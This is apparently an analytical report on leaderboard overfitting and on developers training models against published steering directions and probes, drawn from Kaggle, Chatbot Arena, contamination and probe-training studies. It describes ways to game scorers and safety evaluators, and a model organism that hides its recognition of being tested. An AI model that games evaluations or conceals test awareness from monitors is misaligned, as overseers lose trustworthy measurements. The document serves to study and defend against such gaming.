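Developers who enter whole models could copy the attack by routing prompts between two versions of a model. Someone who submits a single text cannot combine the best answers in this way, because the same text has to work on all test prompts. But with separate scores for each prompt, they could still see which prompts the text fails on.

### The record of ImageNet and Kaggle

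For years, these dangers seemed smaller in practice than in theory. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images in thousands of papers, but the models' ranking stayed much the same when others tested them on newly collected images, although their accuracy changed. A later analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) recount both findings in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* and write that the ImageNet result deeply surprised them.

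Blum and Hardt had already offered a possible explanation, which is that researchers who react only when a new model is clearly better than the last are in effect following the Ladder's rule, even if the leaderboard publishes exact scores.

Kaggle scores entries on one part of the test data during a competition (the public score) and ranks them on another part at the end. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) compared the two scores over the platform's history in *Kaggle Chronicles*, an analysis they note is not peer-reviewed. The average difference was about 5–10% of the range of public scores. That figure doesn't measure overfitting alone, because the two parts of the test can also differ in difficulty.

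The largest differences had other causes as well. In the M5 competition to forecast Walmart sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, because sales had risen every June and the change improved their public scores. Sales didn't follow the pattern that June, and some participants who had avoided the multipliers rose thousands of places. A contest on brain scans had so few samples, about 310, that scores were almost indistinguishable from those of random entries.

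An average over all participants can hide overfitting from small changes made late in a competition. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, examined this in his own entry to a Kaggle contest on measuring muscles in ultrasound images. The public score used 103 images and the private score 206. Late in the contest, he tested 20 small corrections, such as lengthening all measurements from one type of scanner by 3%. Only 9 of the 20 changed the private score in the same direction as the public score. The corrections he kept improved his public score by 0.00921 and worsened his private score by 0.00025.

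Larger changes to the public score were more likely to carry over to the private images. Of 65 changes to Kooklan's entries, 29 moved the public score by at least 0.01, and 23 of those moved the private score in the same direction. Among changes below 0.003, 12 of 21 did, which is close to chance. Kooklan estimates that a late correction had to move the public score by about 0.011 to 0.017 to stand out from the noise, but he had chosen most of his late corrections for effects of 0.002 to 0.004. This is one participant's record, but it shows how tuning can fail without any attempt to cheat. If individual results vary equally, a test with 16 prompts has about 2.5 times as much noise as one with 103 items.

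The reassuring record on ImageNet and Kaggle may not extend to a steering leaderboard. ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images, so luck affects its scores much less. Kaggle awards prizes by private score, so participants who overfit the public score hurt their own chances. A leaderboard with only a public score lacks this deterrent. Competitors can also automate their search to try far more entries than a person could design and keep even small improvements, which Blum and Hardt's explanation doesn't cover.

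Allouah and Duchi add that the old evidence concerns leaderboards with one main score, and that the commercial value of language-model rankings gives developers a reason to game them. Operators of present leaderboards therefore need their own evidence about overfitting, although none of this proves that those leaderboards are badly overfitted.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

When a ranking has commercial value, developers may test many versions of a model before release, as happened on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by visitors' votes. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories in the same data.

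Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. To measure the benefit of private testing, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the uncertainty of the two ratings, so a developer could have gained 17 points by chance. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

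The published margins for the identical copies were about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. The best rating among 27 identical models would then exceed the true one by an average of at most 11 × √(2 ln 27), or about 28 points, according to the formula for the best of k entries. Meta's versions probably differed in quality, so the gain from choosing among them could have reflected real improvement as well as luck.

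Private testing also gave companies more of the questions that visitors ask. The researchers trained models with different shares of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions whose scores closely track the leaderboard. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, so most of the gain was specific to this kind of test.

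Unlike Chatbot Arena, Steering Arena calculates its scores on fixed prompts, so submitting the same text twice can't produce a higher score by chance. But its public scorer lets every competitor test candidates privately, which Chatbot Arena allowed only a few companies to do, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many candidates each competitor tried.

### Published test items and language models

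Public test items can inflate a language model's score even if nobody intends to cheat. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination.

GSM1k was built to measure how much public test items inflate scores in school mathematics. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a widely used public benchmark, and matched their difficulty to the original. A model that can solve such problems without having seen them before should do equally well on both sets. The first version of the paper reported accuracy drops of up to 13% on the new problems, and the latest version reports drops of up to 8%.

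Several families of models did worse on the new set at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems word for word also tended to show larger drops, which suggests that partial memorisation of the published problems had inflated their scores. But the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting, and all the models could solve many of the new problems, so the benchmark was still meaningful.

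SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems in which models repair faults in real software and automated tests check the repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected the 138 for their high failure rate.

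Contamination and faulty tests can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only the original programmer's repair, a model that remembers it has an advantage over one that writes a different correct repair, so the score rewards exposure to the benchmark. Likewise, if a steering leaderboard's seed pairs contain an unintended pattern, developers who study the pairs can exploit it to raise their scores, and improving the intended behaviour may not help.

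Sculley and colleagues propose a strict rule that a test counts as leaked as soon as anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. By this rule, once a leaderboard has collected output texts from a company's closed model, its hidden test prompts are no longer secret, because the company's server has received them.

Even a description of hidden data can help competitors. Sculley and colleagues recall a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes. A research paper had described the test data with summary statistics and a graph, and a few teams found the paper and used it to their advantage. In another contest, competitors could tell artificial radio signals from real background noise because the organisers had generated the signals at a different numerical precision.

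They conclude that when reproducibility conflicts with protection against leaks, evaluators should choose protection. They would replace fixed benchmarks with a repeatable procedure for making new ones, and they recommend competitions as the source. They wrote the paper as Kaggle staff, so they have an interest in recommending competitions, but their examples of leaks come from Kaggle's own contests and don't make the company look good.

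### Errors and reuse in hidden tests

Hiding test items makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, keeps most of its problems private. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version, released in June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. Until the correction, developers and journalists had compared models using scores that depended partly on faulty problems, which most outsiders could not have checked.

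Publishing test items lets outsiders check them for errors, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified had been public since 2024 when OpenAI reported its faulty tests. Because the tests were public, outsiders could confirm the faults themselves. If the seed pairs were secret, only the operator could look for a confound like the one Padia checked for.

A hidden test also loses value each time the operator reports a score on it. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, used the same 100 private tasks in several competitions. By 2024, the organisers had reported roughly 10,000 scores on them, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Even if competitors had fixed all 10,000 entries in advance, Hoeffding's bound would guarantee only that each score was within about 25 percentage points of the entry's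 true accuracy. Competitors saw earlier scores before submitting later entries, so even that guarantee doesn't hold.

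## What happens when developers train models against a published direction

Competitors in Steering Arena can change only the text that goes before the test prompts, but a developer can change the model itself and so can train it towards a published direction. Whether this improves the model's behaviour depends on which model the developer trains and which model's activations the operator measures.

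### Three ways to tune to a direction

The most direct way to train against a published direction is to fine-tune the model that the vector came from. For instance, a developer who downloads OLMo-3-32B could reward the model during training when its activations point along Steering Arena's pro-human vector. The developer would then be using the same vector at the same layer as the leaderboard operator, and could check the score at every training step.

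A developer with a different model can instead run the public seed pairs through it, compute a direction using the public recipe and train towards that direction. The operator then reruns the recipe on the trained model. Because training has changed the activations, the operator may get a different direction from the one the developer trained towards.

Some leaderboards score output texts with a fixed reading model. On these leaderboards, a developer who trains against the direction trains a model to write answers that move the reading model's activations along it. The activations of the developer's own model don't affect the score.

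The published vector has no fixed meaning in an unrelated model. Often the operator cannot compute a score with it because the two models' activations differ in length. OLMo-3-32B's activations hold 5,120 numbers, for example, while Llama-3.1-8B's hold 4,096. Qwen2.5-14B's also hold 5,120, so the calculation would give a result, but each position would stand for something different than it does in OLMo-3-32B.

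Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, the first rising with kindness and the second with text length, so the direction for kindness is (1, 0). If someone swaps the two numbers throughout the model and rearranges the weights to match, the model writes the same text, but (1, 0) now measures length. Separately trained models start from different random weights, and nothing makes them store a concept in the same coordinates.

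Researchers can translate a direction by fitting a linear map between the activations of two models. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text, a translated probe kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance accuracy. The translated mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although only three pairs gave a clear result by the researchers' preset criteria. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a model's answers and moved them between two Gemma 2 models, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others. A score from a translated vector therefore depends on the quality of the map as well as the model.

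### A higher reading without a change in behaviour

Suppose an activation has length one and a cosine of 0.05 with the direction d. Training adds 0.2 along d and changes nothing else. The component along d rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and the squared length becomes

1 + 2 · 0.2 · 0.05 + 0.2² = 1.06

The new cosine is 0.25/√1.06, or about 0.24. It is almost five times as high as before, although the activation is only 3% longer and its component orthogonal to d is unchanged.

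Researchers also steer models by adding a multiple of d, so this change could well affect what the model writes, depending on how later layers use the component along d. When Padia added the pro-human direction to OLMo at layers 40 and 48, the output hardly changed. If a leaderboard measured activations at one of those layers, a developer could raise the score with little effect on behaviour.

A uniform shift along the published direction d affects some scores but not others. If training adds 0.2 along d to every activation, all inner products with d rise by 0.2 and their order stays the same. A score based on how often a prompt of one kind projects higher than a prompt of another would not change, but a ranking by average cosine would place the model higher.

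Training can raise a model's reading along a direction even when that direction has no meaning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on number sequences generated by a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations had moved clearly along the steering vector, even when that vector was random. A developer who trains on the output of a model steered along a leaderboard's direction might therefore raise their own model's score by accident, though the experiment did not involve a leaderboard.

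A gain during training may also disappear on new tasks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction that would help a model answer correctly. One of them, a small trained component, raised its reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. That is too few tasks to rule out a modest benefit.

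### How a direction reads a model's descendants

An operator who scores a fine-tuned model with the original vector needs to know how ordinary training affects the readings. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested this with four Qwen and Llama base models. He trained linear probes to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: a chat model, and a reasoning model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

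The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes' AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931 in the base models. In the successors, it changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On prompts from other sources, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

The probes kept working although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. If the two groups formed round clouds of equal size and rotation were the only change, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation, or 87% for a 30° rotation. The probes kept 88–98% in the reasoning models. A probe measures only movement along its own weight vector, so rotation into other directions need not affect it.

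Tsatsos also tracked 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt began with "How". In the reasoning models, these rotated about as much as the safety directions did, so a 30° rotation in a submitted model is not unusual.

The level of the probes' readings was less stable than their order. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous when applied to the base models, and 38–68% when applied to the reasoning models. On a leaderboard that ranks models by average reading, such a shift could be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

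A direction from the original model can also steer a fine-tuned version even when it fails to detect the relevant concept there. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in words. They then used ten linear probes from the original model to predict when the symbol would appear.

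Just before the model began to reason, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. Another probe, a mean-difference direction computed from prompts that described either a test or real use, had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.50 on three sets and 0.931 on the fourth, BBH. But the first word of a BBH prompt predicted the symbol almost perfectly, and the direction's AUC on BBH dropped to 0.427 once the model started reasoning.

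The same mean-difference direction had a strong effect when Donnelly and colleagues added it to the fine-tuned model's activations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 40.8% of answers when they steered towards "test" and 0.2% when they steered towards "real use", compared with 5.0% without steering. The fine-tuning may not have caused the poor readings. All the probes came from the original model, so the signal may have moved during fine-tuning, or it may never have been readable at that point in the text.

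Steering vectors usually keep only part of their effect when applied to a related model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical performance and swapped them between versions of the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from the chat version gave the base version 28% of the gain it got from its own vectors.

### Toxicity training against linear probes

None of these successors came from training aimed at the direction itself. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, October 2025) reports an experiment that did use probes as a training target. Wehner and Fritz asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. They used a text classifier to label each response as toxic or not, then trained linear probes, each on 500 examples, to predict the label from the average activation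 over the response.

They used the probes in two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 10,000 toxic comments with a penalty added to the usual loss:

loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe stayed fixed while training adjusted the model's weights to reduce the total loss. The aim was for the model to learn from the comments without picking up their tone.

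In preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe picked the most and least toxic. Training then made the less toxic response more likely relative to the other. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with the text classifier choosing the pairs.

Only supervised fine-tuning resembles what a developer would do with a public vector, because its objective includes the activations of the model being trained. In preference training, the probe only sorted texts, using activations from the original model, so changes to activations during training could not affect how it sorted them.

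After training, they measured toxicity on 100 new prompts. They also tested three groups of probes: those used in training, those fitted beforehand but held out of the model's training, and new ones fitted to the finished model.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of probes used in training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
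| Preference training, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference training, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22–23% of responses were toxic. Preference training with one probe lowered the figure to 14%, a slightly smaller reduction than with the text classifier. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the figure, and adding the probe penalty changed it by only 3 percentage points. The standard error of each percentage is about 3 to 5 points, so the penalty may have had no effect. Even the fall from 23% to 14% is less than two standard errors of the difference, if the two measurements are independent. The researchers ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy.

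After fine-tuning with a penalty based on one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. A new probe reached 0.973, so toxicity could still be detected along a slightly different direction. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered the original probe's readings for toxic and non-toxic responses alike and mostly preserved their order. If so, a leaderboard that ranked models by average reading would have shown a clear improvement in a model that was about as toxic as before.

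Detection worsened most in a model trained without any probe. After preference training with the text classifier, a new probe had an AUC of only 0.770. The researchers suggest that using a probe to choose pairs leads the model to preserve the features that the probe detects. They did not test this explanation, and since the probe was used only to choose texts, any such effect must come from which texts were chosen.

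Using ten probes reduced toxicity no more than using one, even though the ten probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. In preference training, the ten probes did improve later detection. For fine-tuning, the researchers compared three ways of combining the probes and chose to use them one after another. This method left 34% of responses toxic even with a weight of 1,000 instead of 1. The researchers conclude that a set of probes is largely unnecessary if new probes can be fitted after training.

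### Fixed and refitted probes

Refitting probes during training, not only afterwards, can make them a better training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared fixed probes with probes refitted after every change to the model. With fixed probes, training reduced the penalty to zero while much of the harmful behaviour remained.

To update the probes, the researchers recorded the model's current activations on the same labelled examples. Two models that had previously complied with harmful requests then gave far fewer harmful answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several, in a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. General abilities changed little, and newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty.

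Even with updated probes, training did not always produce the intended behaviour. The selected versions of the models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. They often treated the request as harmless, and many responses were broken text. Training against a probe can penalise a harmful answer without showing the model what a good answer looks like. In the honesty experiment, the answers stayed coherent.

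A published vector works like a fixed probe, but a developer who has the seed pairs and recipe can recompute the direction throughout training, and the operator can derive it again from the finished model. Rerunning the recipe probably gives developers a better target than a fixed vector, though no one has tested this on a leaderboard. Rerunning it would not correct a flaw in the seed pairs, such as a difference in length between the paired examples.

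### A vector that steered less well after training

Training can also weaken a direction's control over behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) worked with Dolci, a public preference dataset used to train OLMo models. Some of its preferred answers comply with harmful requests, and models refused such requests less often after training on it.

The researchers tried to counter this with a refusal direction computed before the preference training. In one version, they added the direction to the activations while the model trained on the preferred answers. They then added it to the finished model at different strengths and measured how often the model refused.

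The direction steered the model less well after this training. When the researchers recomputed it from the trained model, the loss of effect was smaller but still present. They suggest that the training data pushed towards compliance and the model learned to compensate for the added vector. The direction kept more of its effect when they added it on the rejected answers instead.

A direction that controls behaviour in the original model may therefore not control it in a tuned one. The researchers added the vector during training and did not reward the model for a high reading, so the experiment does not directly test tuning for a score.

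Bhalla and colleagues also tried a method closer to tuning for a score. They changed the reward for an answer y to a prompt x from r(x, y) to

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

where s measures how strongly the answer expresses a concept and can be a projection onto a steering direction. A positive λ discourages the concept and a negative one encourages it. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the method that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

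The method also worked for a personality trait. When a model was trained towards a mean-difference direction for playfulness, a larger weight made its answers more playful, as rated by a language-model judge, but slightly reduced its general performance.

Training against a published direction can also change behaviours that nobody meant to change. When researchers targeted a single formatting habit, such as bold text, other habits such as tables and emojis often changed too. Some linear probes for one habit seemed to detect heavy formatting in general. A developer who trains towards a "pro-human" direction could likewise change the model's politeness or the length of its responses, if the direction partly measures them.

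### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to teach Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims. One set of probes found factual claims in the model's answers and estimated which were false. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each suspect claim, and other probes scored its response. These probes combined activations from many tokens, so they were more complex than a single direction.

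During training, the developer's model wrote a response, a frozen copy of the original model processed the text, and the scoring probes computed the reward from the copy's activations. The developer's model could therefore raise its reward only by writing something different. A shift of 0.2 along a direction in its own activations would not have raised the reward unless it changed the text.

On a leaderboard, a fixed reading model serves the same purpose as the frozen copy, but a developer can still find wording that scores well without being better. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by multiplying the probe's reward by ratings of the text's readability and relevance, though they acknowledge that longer training might make it easier for the model to exploit the probes.

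With the complete system, the model made 58% fewer false claims. Training accounted for only 10 of those percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the text more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without inserted corrections, the trained model's answers contained an average of 63.4 factual claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

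The researchers also tested whether the scoring probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with readings from the frozen copy and once with readings from the trained model. The success rates were essentially the same, so training for a reward from the frozen copy had not visibly degraded the trained model's readings. This check used only one training run.

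Such rewards are also cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing them for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using a large language model with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. A reward computed with a public reading model and a public direction would be similarly cheap, so cost would not stop developers from training against the direction.

### Does narrow tuning leave traces?

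Fine-tuning on a narrow subject often changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, including models trained on false facts about cake baking or on risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the differences between their activations at the first five tokens.

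These differences revealed what the training had been about. When the researchers added them to a model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. A language model that had access to the results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the two versions of the model. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

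The researchers suspect the traces are a form of overfitting to data that all share one theme. When they mixed ordinary training text into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared, but sometimes the model also learned its intended subject less well.

The same comparison could reveal tuning to a leaderboard's direction, though this is an inference and not a finding of that paper. Someone with the original and tuned models could run both on unrelated text, average the difference between their activations, and compute the cosine between that average and the public direction. The fair baseline is the same cosine for other fine-tuned versions of the model, rather than for random vectors, because training changes are not random.

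A high cosine would show that training had moved the model along the direction, but not why. A developer who sincerely trained a model to treat people better might get the same result. A low cosine would not rule out tuning against the direction, because developers commonly mix many kinds of training data. The comparison also requires the weights of both versions, so outsiders could not use it on a closed model.

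### When tuning counts as improvement

If a direction really causes a model to treat people well, a developer who trains a model to move along it makes the model kinder, which is what the leaderboard was supposed to encourage. On this view, publishing the direction helps developers by giving them a useful training target, which they would lose if it were hidden.

Miller, Milli and Hardt give a way to test this claim in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019). They distinguish a prediction Ŷ from the true quantity Y. Someone who responds to a scoring rule improves if the response causes Y to rise, and games the rule if it changes Ŷ but not Y. In the school example, buying books without reading them changes a pupil's predicted ability, whereas reading them may change the pupil's real ability.

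On a steering leaderboard, Ŷ is the reading along the direction and Y is how the model treats people in what it writes. The distinction depends on how the model would have behaved without the tuning, not on whether the developer aimed at the score.

Some evidence suggests that developers can use directions and probes to improve a model's behaviour. Adding Steering Arena's direction made OLMo write more kindly, training towards a playfulness direction made a model more playful, and using updated probes made a model more honest. In each case, researchers judged the result by what the model wrote.

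The argument requires the direction to cause the behaviour in the original model and to keep its effect as training changes the model. The refusal direction in *Anatomy of Post-Training* partly lost its effect during training. If later layers stop responding to the component along d, a developer can still raise Ŷ, but doing so no longer raises Y.

The first part of a leaderboard gain might be improvement and the rest gaming, because a cosine score can keep rising after the behaviour stops changing. Bhalla and colleagues found that refusals rose with steering strength along an S-shaped curve, which flattens at high strength. In the earlier calculation, adding 1 along d instead of 0.2 would raise the cosine from 0.05 to about 0.72, even if the behaviour had already levelled off. Padia found that strong steering at layer 32 could even reverse the effect.

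A direction that reads a behaviour well may be poor to train along, because it may not steer that behaviour well. "Pro-human" also combines 15 value axes, so a developer could improve the average reading by changing only a few of them.

Designing a score that rewards only improvement is difficult in general. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) reports an earlier result that learning such a rule requires solving a causal inference problem. A leaderboard operator therefore has to find out how a model's behaviour changes when training moves its activations along the published direction.

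None of these studies describes a developer who tuned a released model to a leaderboard's public direction. Researchers trained the models for experiments, usually with probes or directions they had made themselves. Developers have a motive to tune for rankings that customers follow, and public benchmark items have already entered training data. But there is no recorded case that a leaderboard operator could use to estimate how often developers would train against a published direction, or whether their models would behave better as a result.

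## Choosing what to publish, when, and how to check for overfitting

Operators can publish part of a leaderboard and withhold the rest, either permanently or until a season ends. Hiding only the steering direction does little, because anyone with the model, the recipe and the seed pairs can compute it. It is more useful to withhold something competitors can't compute. One example is a sealed twin, an unpublished set of seed pairs and test prompts that the operator builds in the same way as the public set.

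| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public recipe with a sealed twin | Shows whether a gain depends on the particular pairs and prompts that are public | Fewer public pairs, and nobody outside can look for mistakes in the sealed ones |
| Hidden test prompts with an open scorer | Competitors can't fit entries to the exact prompts, and outsiders can inspect the formula | Outsiders can't recompute an official score while the prompts are secret |
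| Release at the end of a season | Outsiders can eventually check everything | Mistakes stay hidden during the season, and each season needs new material |
| Rounded or limited scores | Competitors learn less from each submission | Honest competitors can't see small improvements |
| A third party holds the test | Developers can't see the test, and the operator can't favour an entrant | Money, delay and trust in the third party |

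Most real leaderboards combine several of these.

### Public and hidden halves

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, divided a benchmark of 1,670 Thai legal questions, taken from court decisions in 17 fields of law, into three parts. They published 498 questions with the courts' answers and the grading instructions, keep 500 secret for the leaderboard, and hold 672 in reserve in case the secret set leaks. They drew the public and secret sets by the same method, so a model that hasn't trained on the public questions should do about equally well on both.

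They tested this with 13 open-weight models. The public and secret scores differed by 0.05 points out of 10 on average and by 0.16 at most. They treat a gap of this size as normal and conclude that a new model has seen the public cases if its public score is far above its secret score.

"Far ahead" has to mean a gap well above 0.16, because a fourteenth model no different from the first 13 would still have a 1 in 14 chance of having the largest gap. The 13 models also answered every question three times, while most of the other models on the leaderboard answered once. Scores based on one answer per question contain more random error, so the normal gap for those models is probably larger.

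Replacing the secret set with one of the same balance would also require new cases, because the reserve has too few from the smallest field. The secret set uses 29 or 30 cases from each field, and the smallest field has only 56, nearly all of which are already in the public and secret sets. An operator who plans to replace a steering leaderboard's seed pairs should therefore count the spare pairs on each value axis separately.

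Thirteen of the 33 ranked models are available only through their companies' servers, and the three language models that grade the answers come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Under Sculley and colleagues' strict rule, the secret set has already leaked, because these companies' servers have received it. An operator who scores open-weight models on local machines avoids this problem.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, uses a similar division for AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons drew 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts at random from one pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). It published a tenth of the practice prompts and gives developers the rest on request. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the hidden set while it watches for overfitting.

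MLCommons also keeps the evaluator secret. The evaluator is a group of language models that classify each answer as safe or unsafe. A developer with a copy could use it to block every answer it would mark as unsafe, so the chatbot would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

The same trick would work on a steering leaderboard that scores output texts with a public reading model and a public direction. A developer could generate 32 answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest reading, without training the model.

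Keeping the evaluator secret is a serious problem here, because evaluator error was the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues observed. The evaluator often marks safe answers as unsafe, and the uncertainty can span several grades. The same bias affects the models that MLCommons uses for comparison, which reduces its effect on grades, but outsiders can't examine the evaluator to see how well this works.

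According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can run the practice prompts offline with an open evaluator or online with the secret one. Online practice gives them a close estimate of the official result, but also repeated feedback from the evaluator that MLCommons wants to protect.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing practice results. This stops companies from advertising a good practice run, but taken literally, it would also stop an independent researcher from publishing a failed replication. A research leaderboard shouldn't copy the rule, but it can require people to label unofficial scores as unofficial.

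AILuminate also limits what official scores reveal by using five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires at most 0.1% unsafe answers. The other grades compare a model with a reference based on the best small open-weight models. A model is "Good" if its share of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share. If the reference gives 2% unsafe answers, a developer could cut a model's share from 2.8% to 1.2%, a drop of more than half, and its overall grade would still be "Good". On a steering leaderboard, the Ladder limits feedback in a similar way but lets competitors see smaller gains.

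### Aurelius: hidden prompts and an open scorer

The Aurelius steering competition ranks steering directions themselves. Macrocosmos announces a concept, such as birthday cakes or hedging language, and competitors submit a unit vector and a strength α. The scorer adds α times the vector to the activations at layer 32 of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model while the model answers 150 hidden prompts. A fixed word list or similar detector then checks which answers express the concept.

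The scorer rescales the result so that the unsteered model gets 0 and a perfect result is 1:

score = (rate with steering − rate without steering) / (1 − rate without steering)

If the unsteered model hedges in 20% of its answers and the steered model in 60%, the score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

Macrocosmos builds the scorer from public code and pins the software image by its hash, a short code computed from the image file, so changing the file changes the code. It also uses the same type of graphics processor for every entry in a round. Competitors can therefore practise with the real scorer on their own prompts, but they can't fit a vector to the prompts that decide the round.

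A round normally lasts one day, and Macrocosmos scores all the entries together at the end, so nobody can adjust an entry in response to its score until the next round. After scoring, each competitor gets a file with the prompts and the model's answers. The submissions become public after a day, which lets others check, build on or copy the winning vector. The same concept can stay in use for several rounds, so delaying the scores continues to protect against overfitting only if later rounds use prompts that earlier files haven't revealed.

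The first version of such a contest rewards broken text, because a competitor can set α so high that the model repeats "birthday cake" endlessly and the detector finds the concept every time. According to Macrocosmos, useful strengths lie between about 12,000 and 16,000, and the model becomes repetitive above 20,000.

Macrocosmos first answered this with a penalty on strong steering. The scorer multiplies the score, before rescaling, by

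exp(−push / 555,000)

where push is the total absolute amount of steering. An entry with a push of 555,000 keeps 37% of its score, and one with half that push keeps 61%. If two vectors express the concept equally often, the gentler one wins.

The later addition is a coherence gate. The unsteered model checks whether each answer coherently follows the instruction in its prompt. An answer that fails counts as zero, however strongly it expresses the concept. Suppose an entry produces hedging in 95% of its answers, but only 10% of its answers are coherent. With the 20% baseline above, it would score 0.94 without the gate or the penalty. With the gate, at most 10% of its answers count, so it scores below the unsteered model.

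Both fixes have side effects. The gate rejects roughly 15–20% of ordinary unsteered answers, so even a very good vector loses points. The gate also applies to the unsteered baseline, which keeps the comparison fairly even, but the penalty for strong steering does not. If the unsteered model expresses a concept in 30% of its answers, a vector that doubles this to 60% with a push of 555,000 is left with only 22% after the penalty and scores below zero.

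Neither fix helps if the word list is a poor measure of the concept. A vector can make the model write coherent text full of positive words without making its overall message more positive, and competitors can see which words count by reading the open scorer. Hidden prompts don't prevent this, because the vector works on any prompt. An operator who publishes a scorer needs another measurement, such as blind human ratings, to find this kind of flaw.

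### Releasing everything after the season

Hidden tests can be published once models have been scored. In *LLM Olympiad*, Jan Christian Blaise Cruz and Alham Fikri Aji propose an exam for language models that works this way. They object to closed benchmarks in general, and they also argue that splitting a benchmark into public and private sets isn't enough, because developers still know what kind of task to prepare for and can tune their models to it.

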